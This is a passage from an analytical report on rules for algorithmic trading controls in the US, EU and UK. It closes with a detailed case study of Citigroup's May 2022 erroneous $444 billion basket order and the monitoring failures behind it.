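To find that out, researchers would need to count erroneous orders and the losses they caused before and after the change, ideally comparing brokers that had to add checks with brokers that already had them. The SEC believed in 2010 that most brokers already had some pre-trade controls, so any reduction in losses may have come mostly at those that had offered naked access.

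### Supervising algorithms and registering their designers

The Market Access Rule deals mainly with orders on their way to market. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, also covers the development of algorithms, in two notices that its document *Market Access Rule* lists as further guidance. Regulatory Notice 15-09, FINRA's 2015 guidance on supervising algorithmic trading, covers risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. It suggests that a committee from several disciplines assess the risks of algorithmic trading, and calls for regular contact between compliance staff and the people who develop the strategies. Goldman's new software shows why that contact has to include monitoring staff too.

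Regulatory Notice 16-21 announced a binding requirement that took effect in January 2017. Anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in equities must register as a securities traders' representative and pass an examination. The same applies to anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. A junior programmer working under a registered lead developer generally does not have to register. A router can count as an algorithmic strategy only if it does more than forward whole orders.

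Registration makes it clearer who is answerable for an algorithm, and the examination gives its designers some knowledge of trading rules. This could help keep designers from unknowingly writing algorithms that place illegal, manipulative orders. It would do less to prevent technical failures, because the examination does not test programming and the requirement does not cover a technician who only installs finished code, as at Knight, or an employee who only lifts blocks, as at Goldman.

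### Fines and findings up to 2026

Firms paid about $80 million in fines during the rule's first ten years, about a sixth of what Knight lost in 2012, according to *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, by the lawyers Bashur and Eckert (2021). When errors cost the firm itself money, the loss is probably a stronger incentive to prevent them than the fine. Fines matter more when exchanges cancel the bad trades, as they did after the Anadarko crash, because the firm may then lose little while other investors deal with the disruption.

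Bashur and Eckert call the rule's history "regulation by enforcement", because firms have had to piece together what it requires from informal guidance and other firms' penalties. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), for example, contains answers from SEC staff that the Commission itself has neither approved nor disapproved. Firms could learn from the Merrill case that Merrill's limits were too high, but not what limits would have been acceptable.

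Excessive limits remained a problem after Merrill. FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA* reports that the firm's price limits were generally looser than the numerical guidelines for clearly erroneous trades, so they could let through trades that an exchange might later cancel as obvious mistakes. The firm had not documented any reason for choosing those limits. Its supervision of soft blocks was also deficient, and its check for repeated orders imposed a hard block only above 50,000 messages. In October 2020, the firm began introducing price limits that varied with the price of the security.

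In its findings for 2026, FINRA still reports firms without reasonable order limits or preset capital and credit thresholds. It also recommends that firms test their market access controls periodically and base the chief executive's annual certification on the results. The findings come from firms that FINRA examined, so they do not show how common these failures are or whether they have become rarer since 2011.

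### Principles for futures markets

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed detailed rules called Regulation AT. These would have required some proprietary trading firms to register, prescribed risk controls and testing, and given the CFTC access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to the last provision because their code contains trading secrets. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles instead.

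The principles require each exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. Firms that clear futures trades for customers have separate duties to set risk limits and screen orders against them.

The main argument for principles is that exchanges can change their controls as technology changes, without waiting for a new federal rule. An exchange also sees every order on its market and can apply the same check to all of them. Some brokers made this argument in 2010 when they asked the SEC to put exchanges in charge of certain pre-trade checks. The SEC welcomed checks by exchanges but kept primary responsibility with brokers. At Knight, an exchange could not have known that a customer's parent order had already been filled, because it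 saw only the child orders.

Detailed rules specify what firms must build and make it easier for a regulator to show that something is missing. The Market Access Rule is only partly detailed, since it specifies the kinds of control but lets the broker set the numbers. A single maximum order size for all stocks would not have solved Merrill's problem, because a limit suitable for Google would be far too high for a rarely traded stock. A rule could instead tie the limit to each stock's usual volume and require a written reason for any exception. That would have exposed Merrill's limits on paper before an error occurred, but it would not have stopped an employee from lifting Goldman's circuit breakers.

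## The European and British rules on real-time monitoring

European law requires a firm to have someone watch its algorithms while they trade, whereas the US Market Access Rule leaves that decision to the firm. The requirement took effect in January 2018 with MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and Britain kept it after Brexit.

*Article 17 Algorithmic trading* of MiFID II requires a firm to have "effective systems and risk controls suitable to the business it operates". Its trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity and appropriate limits, and not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The detailed requirements are in RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016).

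### Staff, testing and release

RTS 6 requires a firm to employ enough people with the skills to manage its algorithms, and to keep those skills up to date. Risk and compliance staff must know enough about algorithmic trading to follow up automatic alerts, and must have the authority to challenge traders whose algorithms cause disorder. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the detail. They must also be able at any time to reach whoever operates the kill function, unless they can operate it themselves.

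Before releasing an algorithm, the firm tests it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off if necessary. Conformance tests check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release.

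In a controlled deployment, the firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the number of exchanges it may use, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. The Commission wants these limits to be cautious and monitoring to be more intensive at this stage, even if the algorithm has already run well on another exchange.

A designated person must also review each material change to the live systems before the firm makes it. The firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Such a review might not have prevented Knight's failure, because the mistake happened during installation. The firm must also tell the traders in charge, compliance and the risk function about any change in how its systems work. In 2013, this rule would have required Goldman Sachs to tell its options traders. Goldman would have had to tell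 its monitoring unit, Mission Control, only if that unit counted as part of the risk function.

Once a year the firm assesses itself against RTS 6 and writes a validation report. The risk function drafts the report with help from technical staff, internal audit checks it where the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies. It must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months. The American rule relies on the chief executive's signature at the end of the annual review, whereas RTS 6 also specifies who writes and audits the review.

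### Limits, exposure and the kill function

Like the American rule, RTS 6 lists the kinds of pre-trade control required but lets each firm set the limits. It requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, a cap on messages, and a limit on repeated executions similar to the one in FIA's guidance.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that a control has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. An employee acting alone, as one did at Goldman, could not satisfy both conditions.

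Post-trade controls have to run continuously. The firm must be able to calculate its outstanding exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. Goldman's calculation every 30 minutes would not meet this requirement. The firm must also reconcile its logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if they supply the data in real time. Trade surveillance can be slower, with automatic alerts due at the start of the next trading day. The accuracy of these alerts depends on the accuracy of the order and trade records.

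The kill function must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. To use it selectively, staff need to know where an order came from, so the firm must be able to trace each one to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Knight's staff could not quickly tell which system was buying the unwanted shares. RTS 6 covers shutting down an algorithm in its separate business continuity rules, which also require a policy on when to use the kill function.

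### Who must watch, and how quickly

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm that is sending orders to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code in real time, including its clients' trading, for signs of disorder. If the firm trades across several markets or asset classes, it must also monitor for disorder across them. Disorder here means harm to the market, so an algorithm that steadily loses the firm's money in a calm market is mainly a matter for the exposure controls.

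The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor its trading in real time. The risk staff count as independent if they do not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. They may work for an outside company. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders and that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. A firm whose technology support staff monitor trading all day would still need someone else to do the independent monitoring, even if those staff usually notice faults first.

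The rules require alerts to appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. In that time, the SEC's hypothetical faulty algorithm, which sends 1,000 orders a second, would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in total. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost the firm about $850,000.

The rules set no numerical deadline for people to respond to alerts. Monitoring staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible after an alert. The European Commission adds that "as soon as possible" takes account of a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. If an alert arrives in four seconds and staff take ten minutes to act on it, the firm has met the five-second limit for alerts, but at Knight's rate it would have lost about $100 million. The five-second rule therefore does little to limit losses unless automatic controls restrict the firm's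 position while staff investigate.

The firm also largely decides which events should produce an alert. RTS 6 requires one when an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. Other alerts must help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities", so the firm needs some record of what it expects each algorithm to do. Staff at Knight received 97 emails about Power Peg well before trading went wrong, but the firm had not defined them as alerts.

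RTS 6 is less exact about how much authority monitoring staff must have. They must start remedial action where necessary, which can include an orderly withdrawal from the market. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach them at all times. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. But RTS 6 does not require the person monitoring trading to be able to use the kill function alone.

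A firm could therefore comply even if its monitoring staff have to telephone a senior colleague before stopping anything. Requiring approval can be reasonable because cancelling every order can leave a hedge half complete, but making the call and explaining the problem takes time. RTS 6 also sets no maximum number of algorithms or alerts per person, although someone responsible for 300 algorithms cannot watch each one closely.

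### What the PRA expects of banks

The PRA added its own expectations for banks and the largest investment firms in supervisory statement SS5/18, which took effect in June 2018. The expectations cover all of a firm's algorithmic trading, including spot foreign exchange, which is not a regulated instrument.

SS5/18 is clearer than RTS 6 about the power to intervene. Under it, a bank needs a way to carry out the risk function's decisions to restrict trading. Risk limits often sit inside the trading desk's own systems, so a risk manager may have the authority to lower a limit but no access to the setting. In that case, the PRA wants a policy stating who will change the setting when the risk function tells them to.

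The PRA also defines kill switches more broadly, as controls that stop trading or cut off a user's access. The bank must decide in advance what happens to orders it has already placed, and write down what to consider when stopping and restarting trading. Knight's staff had no such written guidance.

Each algorithm needs an owner who is accountable for its use and performance, and a senior manager must be responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole. Before an algorithm is approved, the trading desk, the risk function and other control functions each sign off on the risks it would pose in their area under normal and severe conditions. The PRA treats a regional variant as a new algorithm that needs separate testing.

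In *Algorithmic trading* (2018), its response to consultation comments, the PRA slightly weakened one expectation by dropping the word "immediately" from the requirement that inventories and documentation be available to everyone who oversees algorithmic trading. It did not consider its changes significant. The word makes no difference for an annual review, but it matters to someone who needs the kill-switch procedure during an incident.

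### Ten principal trading firms

The FCA's 2025 review gives some evidence of how firms apply RTS 6. FCA staff read the latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents from ten large, medium and small principal trading firms. They then requested data and met the firms to look more closely at particular areas.

The FCA found that firms' self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, but the FCA also found weaknesses in compliance knowledge, ownership and staffing around those controls, and these were partly connected. Where compliance staff had little oversight of the trading controls, some also understood them poorly. Some self-assessments left out the compliance training requirement, and checking it might have exposed this problem.

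Some inventories did not list who could operate each algorithm, which monitoring staff would need to know to call the right person. Some firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them and relied on the suppliers' simulation testing.

Other firms went well beyond the minimum. Some required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small, and some looked for material changes that staff had misclassified as minor. Some also re-reviewed random samples of closed surveillance alerts.

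The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that two firms had to give attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm has made, or will make, specific improvements. The FCA had sent firms no further data requests since completing the review.

Ten firms are too few to support conclusions about the whole sector. If one in ten of all such firms had inadequate pre-trade controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35 percent of the time. Two attestations out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 3 to 56 percent, and the FCA does not state that it chose the firms at random. The review is better evidence of what can go wrong, because a weakness at even one supervised firm shows that the annual self-assessment does not always prevent such weaknesses.

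The review also relied heavily on documents the firms wrote about themselves. Its published findings cover governance, testing, trading controls and surveillance, but have no section on real-time monitoring. They do not report how quickly staff responded to alerts, how often anyone stopped an algorithm, or how much the firms lost through errors. The finding that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls is therefore not evidence that their monitoring worked.

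### ESMA's wide definition of algorithmic trading

ESMA's 2026 briefing grew out of a joint exercise by EU regulators in 2024. That exercise followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets, which began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. The regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

ESMA defines "algorithmic trading" broadly. Trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves every order before it is sent. The definition excludes simple routing to an exchange and processing after the trade. It also excludes programs that only identify investment opportunities, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

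ESMA treats trading as algorithmic when a computer chooses a parameter of the order, even if a trader approves each order, because approval does not change the fact that the computer chose it. There are good practical reasons for this reading, since a trader who approves hundreds of computer-generated prices a day may check very few of them. Some firms might object that approving an order is intervening, and that MiFID II refers to trading with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA's reading makes that phrase almost redundant, and it brings under RTS 6 some firms that may have thought they were trading manually.

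ESMA expects firms' pre-trade controls to limit the size and value of the parent order as well as each child order. The controls should also check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent, which Knight's did not do.

Hard blocks are compulsory. A trader must not be able to get round one by splitting the order, or to override it with a colleague's consent unless the firm has first reviewed the limit thoroughly. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests making the trader do something active to dismiss one, such as entering the order again. This would make it harder to click through warnings out of habit. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the monitoring staff, who might notice a pattern that the trader no longer sees.

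Firms should document the reasons for their limits, supported by quantitative data, and count how often each control triggers. A low count may mean that a limit is too high, as at Merrill Lynch, or that traders make few mistakes. To tell which, a firm would have to compare the limit with its normal order sizes.

A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains responsible for it. The firm must help set the limits and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that outsources its whole risk function still needs someone in-house to contribute to the limits from a risk perspective. The firms in the FCA's review that did not understand the algorithms they had bought would struggle to meet these expectations.

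### Small changes and AI

RTS 6 requires new testing after a substantial update, which gives firms a reason to classify changes as minor. In 2018, the PRA warned banks against splitting a significant change into smaller ones that receive less rigorous tests. ESMA adds that this can also happen unintentionally, when a long series of small recalibrations adds up to a material change that nobody has tested.

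Suppose a firm retrains a strategy every week, and each retraining raises its typical order size by 2 percent. The firm counts a change of 10 percent or more as material. No single week's change reaches that threshold, but after five weeks the total increase passes 10 percent, and after a year the orders are 2.8 times their original size. The firm would detect this growth if it compared each version with the last one it fully tested, instead of with the previous week's.

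ESMA calls a change material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example of when to consider retesting. ESMA describes retesting in these cases as good practice and accepts that its extent depends on the firm's business. So although a strict reading could require a firm that retrains every night to run the full tests every day, the firm could reasonably run a short automatic comparison each night and keep the full tests for larger changes.

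Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, a classification that would bring strict obligations, but the list of high-risk uses can be reviewed each year. ESMA therefore works through the existing rules, asking national regulators to check how firms take account of AI in their annual self-assessments. It also tells firms setting pre-trade limits to consider the full range of signals an AI model might produce, including when the model can give different answers to the same input.

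ESMA also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. This goes somewhat further than the text of RTS 6. A compliance officer can know a neural network's inputs, its purpose and the limits that apply to it without being able to explain why it bought a particular share. ESMA does not specify how detailed an explanation must be.

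Many firms would struggle to meet a demanding standard. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 46 percent of British financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. The survey covered all of financial services, so the figures for trading firms may differ.

### Changes to the rules up to 2026

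ESMA's briefing does not bind firms, and they do not have to explain departures from it. In its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS nevertheless advises treating the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The EU has also amended Article 17. The current version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, refers to the EU's 2022 regulation on digital resilience in its requirement for resilient systems with enough capacity.

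British regulators have mostly been moving existing rules into their own rulebooks. In October 2025 the FCA transferred a related set of EU rules, on how investment firms organise themselves, into its Handbook without changing their substance (FCA, *PS25/13*, 2025). The PRA made a similar transfer and updated the cross-references in RTS 6, according to CMS's *MiFID Org Reg Moved to FCA and PRA Rulebooks*. Firms must still produce the annual validation report.

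In March 2026 the FCA promised to keep monitoring firms' use of algorithms, to review its conduct rules for wholesale markets and to impose "fewer prescriptive or pre-emptive checks". CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* calls the FCA's comments on algorithms high-level compared with ESMA's in-depth briefing. A further FCA consultation, *CP26/30* (2026), closed on 16 October and concentrates on trade reporting and market structure. The wording of the EU and UK rules is still nearly the same, but ESMA is giving more detailed instructions on how to apply them while the FCA wants to prescribe less.

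### How much "suitable" leaves open

MiFID II does not define "suitable to the business it operates", and the PRA's rulebook repeats the phrase. RTS 6 adds other imprecise terms, such as "sufficient" staff and "timely" responses. A firm can decide that two people are sufficient and learn only after an accident that its regulator disagrees. Bashur and Eckert complained of similar uncertainty under the American rule.

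The argument for not fixing the size of a monitoring team in law is that monitoring should be proportionate to the business. A firm with three strategies on one exchange does not need the same team as a bank that runs hundreds of algorithms in thirty markets, and any single number would be too large for the firm or too small for the bank. RTS 6 requires firms to consider the nature, scale and complexity of their business, and it allows a small firm to use an outside company for independent monitoring.

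RTS 6 also limits proportionality. Every firm, however small, must have a kill function and independent monitoring, generate alerts within five seconds, produce an annual report and test its systems at twice peak volume. Firms have discretion mainly over the depth of each control and its numerical settings.

Given that discretion, some firms evidently did less than their trading required. The FCA found significant variation in sophistication and compliance among the ten firms, even after allowing for differences in their businesses.

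The case for flexible wording is strong for order limits, because the right maximum depends on the stock, the strategy and the firm's capital. It is weaker for response times, because a faulty algorithm can lose money as quickly at a small firm as at a large one, and the small firm usually has less capital to absorb the loss. Regulators could require every firm to run unannounced drills and record how long its staff took to stop an algorithm, but let each firm decide the size of its team.

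## Citigroup, May 2022: three monitoring teams and one trader

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Three teams at the firm shared the real-time monitoring of algorithms that British rules require, but none stopped the selling. The trader found the mistake about ten minutes after the first orders reached the market, then cancelled the remaining orders. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

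The most detailed accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the two British regulators explain why they fined the firm. Both notices resulted from settlements, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. Like the SEC's order on Knight Capital, the notices are better evidence about the software than about the people using it.

### Fifty-eight million units

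It was a public holiday in Britain, but many exchanges in continental Europe were open. A client had asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks company shares in many countries. The trade would leave the firm exposed to a fall in share prices. To hedge part of that exposure, a trader on the Delta One desk, which deals in derivatives that closely follow share prices, planned to start by selling $58 million of European shares.

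A spreadsheet tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable that morning. At 08:54 London time the trader entered the sale directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, by choosing a ready-made European index. PTE accepted the size of a basket (a group of shares traded together) either in dollars or in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

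The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The data feed that supplied this price was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value. FIA's guidance recommends blocking orders when market data look wrong, but PTE substituted a price that made the order's size appear correct.

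### 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

At 08:56, PTE opened a single window containing 711 warnings. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read them all. PTE did not require this. It offered "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override.

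One of the soft blocks was meant to catch this kind of mistake by warning traders when the total value of a basket, which Citigroup called the wave notional, exceeded $100 million. The block triggered, but PTE could not calculate the total without the missing price. The message, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The warning and the field that the trader checked both failed because they depended on the same kind of market data.

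PTE then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" giving the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, treats the case as a lesson in screen design. The FCA made a similar criticism, arguing that a good pop-up makes a trader pause and review the order. A window that began with the basket's total value would have been better than 711 lines about individual stocks. But the total shown in the final confirmation, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, did not help.

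Habit may explain part of this. In November 2020 another hedging basket on the Delta One desk went wrong, causing a minor loss, after a software change mistakenly applied price limits to the firm's own trades. The trader had closed a PTE warning about the limits and said afterwards that traders often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and limit prices. If most warnings come from faulty data, clicking through them is usually right, and a trader has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

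### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

PTE had hard blocks for any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which cancelled 58 orders. The other 291 went to CitiSmart, the firm's electronic trading system, which rejected seven because data were missing or the market was closed. CitiSmart passed the remaining 284 to a slicing algorithm that was to spread the sales over the day, roughly in line with normal trading volume. While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders.

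| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended while executing | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Citigroup's loss | | $48 million |

The figures for the last few stages do not quite add up. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, which is $1.4 billion more than the reported figure. This difference matches the amount sold, so the FCA may have already subtracted the sales.

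Automatic controls cancelled, refused or suspended 94 percent of the basket by value. Most of the rest stayed unsold because the algorithm sold only about $100 million of shares a minute. A faster algorithm could have sold many times that. Citigroup's loss averaged $3.5 million a minute, about a third of Knight's.

The sales were still large enough to upset a thin holiday market. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the start. The fall was steeper in some countries: Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash in European*, reported a drop of more than 5 percent in Belgium's main index and 7.9 percent in Sweden's. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the temporary loss in the value of European shares at €300 billion, more than 200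 times the value of what Citigroup sold. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, blamed the algorithms and stop orders that the first sales set off at other firms. (A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level.)

The trader found the error at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected the screen of the desk's positions to show a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

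### The desk on leave and the desk that covered for it

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored how CitiSmart handled orders from Citigroup's own trading desks. It belonged to the technology division and could release suspended orders back to the market. The desk was understaffed, and one post had been vacant for a year despite the firm's attempts to fill it. On the morning of 2 May, its staff were on planned leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the faulty orders entered CitiSmart, the desk handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk.

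The handover followed what both regulators call a "general understanding" that the Electronic Execution desk would step in whenever the other desk was unstaffed. The Electronic Execution desk usually looked after outside clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions on the internal desks. One of its members took over the monitoring screen.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, this screen received 284 alerts, each reporting an incoming order worth more than $25 million. The alerts were for information only and did not hold up the orders. The PRA found that staff could see from the screen that the orders all came from one desk and one trader. Reports of suspended orders then began to arrive. The Electronic Execution desk escalated none of them.

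As prices fell, its staff telephoned trading desks around the firm and searched the newswires for a cause, while clients asked them about the fall. They did not connect it with a Citigroup order until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order. One of them was responsible for watching a screen that showed information about the cause, but they were looking for an event in the market, not an error inside the firm.

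The screen had also caused trouble in May 2018, when a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, which would have moved the client's position without affecting the market. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The Electronic Execution desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. It didn't see the rejected sale until after the auction had closed. The firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

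The monitoring screen did not link the two orders or sort alerts by size, so staff had worked through the alerts one by one. The trader had not told the desk about the trade either. After this incident, Citigroup concluded that it needed to rank alerts by order value and communicate better about large trades. In 2022, a single line showing that one trader had sent $189 billion of orders in six seconds would have been much harder to miss than 284 separate alerts.

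### Eight alerts and an email

The E-Trading Risk and Controls team monitored electronic trading in every asset class. Citigroup had set it up in 2018 to meet the new requirement for independent real-time monitoring, although it was part of the first line of defence. The team used a separate system, HALO, which collected selected alerts from the firm's trading systems. On 2 May HALO filtered out all but eight of the alerts in one category.

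The notices are inconsistent about which category the filtered alerts belonged to. The FCA's summary refers to "information alerts", which reported large incoming orders, but the same notice later refers to "message rate suspension alerts", which reported that CitiSmart had suspended an order for sending too many messages. The PRA also uses both descriptions, and it adds that HALO filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That leaves eight, whereas removing 226 of the 284 information alerts would leave 58. A separate price control suspended eight orders, which, added to the 234, gives the total of 242 suspended orders. The filtered alerts were therefore probably about suspensions.

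The distinction affects how one judges the team, because an alert about a $500 million order in a single stock is alarming on its own, while eight suspensions for sending too many messages could look like a routine technical problem. In the second case, the filter would have hidden the scale of the incident as well as most of its parts.

The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, more than half an hour after the alerts and 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later. The notices give no reason for using email. Email is a poor way to report a possible emergency to a colleague covering for an absent desk while clients call about a falling market.

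Staff at the exchanges noticed the fall sooner but had trouble finding anyone at Citigroup to ask about it. According to a summary of the exchange's disciplinary decision, reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges identified Citigroup as the largest seller and tried to reach the person registered as its head of trading, who no longer held that post. They needed several calls and messages to find the people in charge. Nasdaq learned the cause at 10:09 London time, and only because it had contacted Citigroup. Citigroup objected that the outdated entry was one of five contact points, but the disciplinary committee still found a breach.

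### The limits that were missing or too loose

Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The firm never added this block to the European version of PTE. Both regulators call it the primary control against errors in basket size, and it would have cancelled the entire $444 billion basket before any order reached CitiSmart.

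Another hard block in London rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The trader's orders went through the algorithms, so they faced only a soft block, at 30 percent. Citigroup may have thought slow execution made large orders safer, though neither notice gives a reason. The FCA found that the 95 percent limit would also have stopped the whole basket.

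The $2 billion limit for a single stock did apply, but it was far too high. The average order in the $444 billion basket was worth less than $1.3 billion, so an order of that size could pass even though the basket's total was impossibly large.

CitiSmart also suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The threshold was 5 percent until March 2020, when the Electronic Execution desk raised it to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. That was sensible at the time, since a 5 percent limit could have interrupted many legitimate orders, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next 26 months. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the old threshold would have reduced the sales significantly. Some sales would still have gone through, because the control acts only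 after the price has moved.

### A million child orders in May 2021

A year before the $444 billion basket, an automatic control at Citigroup and the people monitoring it had already failed together. In January 2021 the business asked the technology team to switch off some checks in its order router, because CitiSmart already performed the same checks earlier in an order's path. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the router's check for duplicate child orders, along with checks on volume and price, and nobody noticed for four months.

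In May a client sent an order for algorithmic execution, and the router began producing about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity at 14:27. A Citigroup IT support team then asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by hand, finishing by 14:45. The router had generated 1,066,493 child orders, which takes just under half an hour at 600 a second, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes when the exchange noticed it. About 60 percent of the orders came in the 18 minutes after that.

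The firm's monitoring staff missed the fault because their alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled. An absence of alerts could mean either that the router was sending no duplicates or that it had stopped checking for them. The exchange could see the problem because it was counting the messages it received.

Citigroup tested the controls within each system but did not follow an order from entry in PTE through CitiSmart and the router to the market. An end-to-end test could have revealed that once a trader overrode PTE's soft blocks, the later systems had very little to stop an oversized basket.

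### Four years of internal warnings

Citigroup's internal auditors had reported problems on the Delta One desk in June 2018, when they judged 79 percent of the controls they reviewed to be effective. In November 2020 they reviewed a larger set of 31 controls and judged 61 percent effective. Eight of the 31 were designed to prevent errors and 23 to detect them afterwards. People operated 28 of the 31 by hand. The desk also relied on manual workarounds, including 87 tools, mostly spreadsheets, that Citigroup used globally for work such as pricing and booking trades.

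In August 2020 an audit of other share-trading desks, some of which also used PTE, found that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could get through and "potentially cause market disruption", which closely matched what happened 21 months later. An audit in September 2021 found that independent real-time monitoring existed in some areas but had to be extended, and gave a rating of "Considerable Improvements Needed".

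Some audits were more reassuring. In November 2020 auditors gave the Electronic Execution business a poor overall rating but concluded that the automated pre-trade checks and the monitoring of their alerts were well designed and working. That may have been right for the desk's usual work with client orders, but it was little help in predicting what the desk would do when covering for another team.

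Changes to limits were also poorly supervised. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum trade size in a system that sends price quotes to clients. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders did not know this. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the total overstates the extra risk, but it shows that the approval process was not working. An outside review in 2022 found that the firm's inventory of mandatory controls did not include PTE's limits on price and average daily volume, so staff who reviewed the inventory each year would not have seen those limits or where they failed to apply.

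The PRA criticised the firm's controls every year from 2018 to 2021. In August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied in March 2021, acknowledging weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listing 59 improvements. The firm completed most of its planned repairs before May 2022, but it had not copied the New York limit.

### Fines and repairs

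The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 percent discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the £480.8 million of revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

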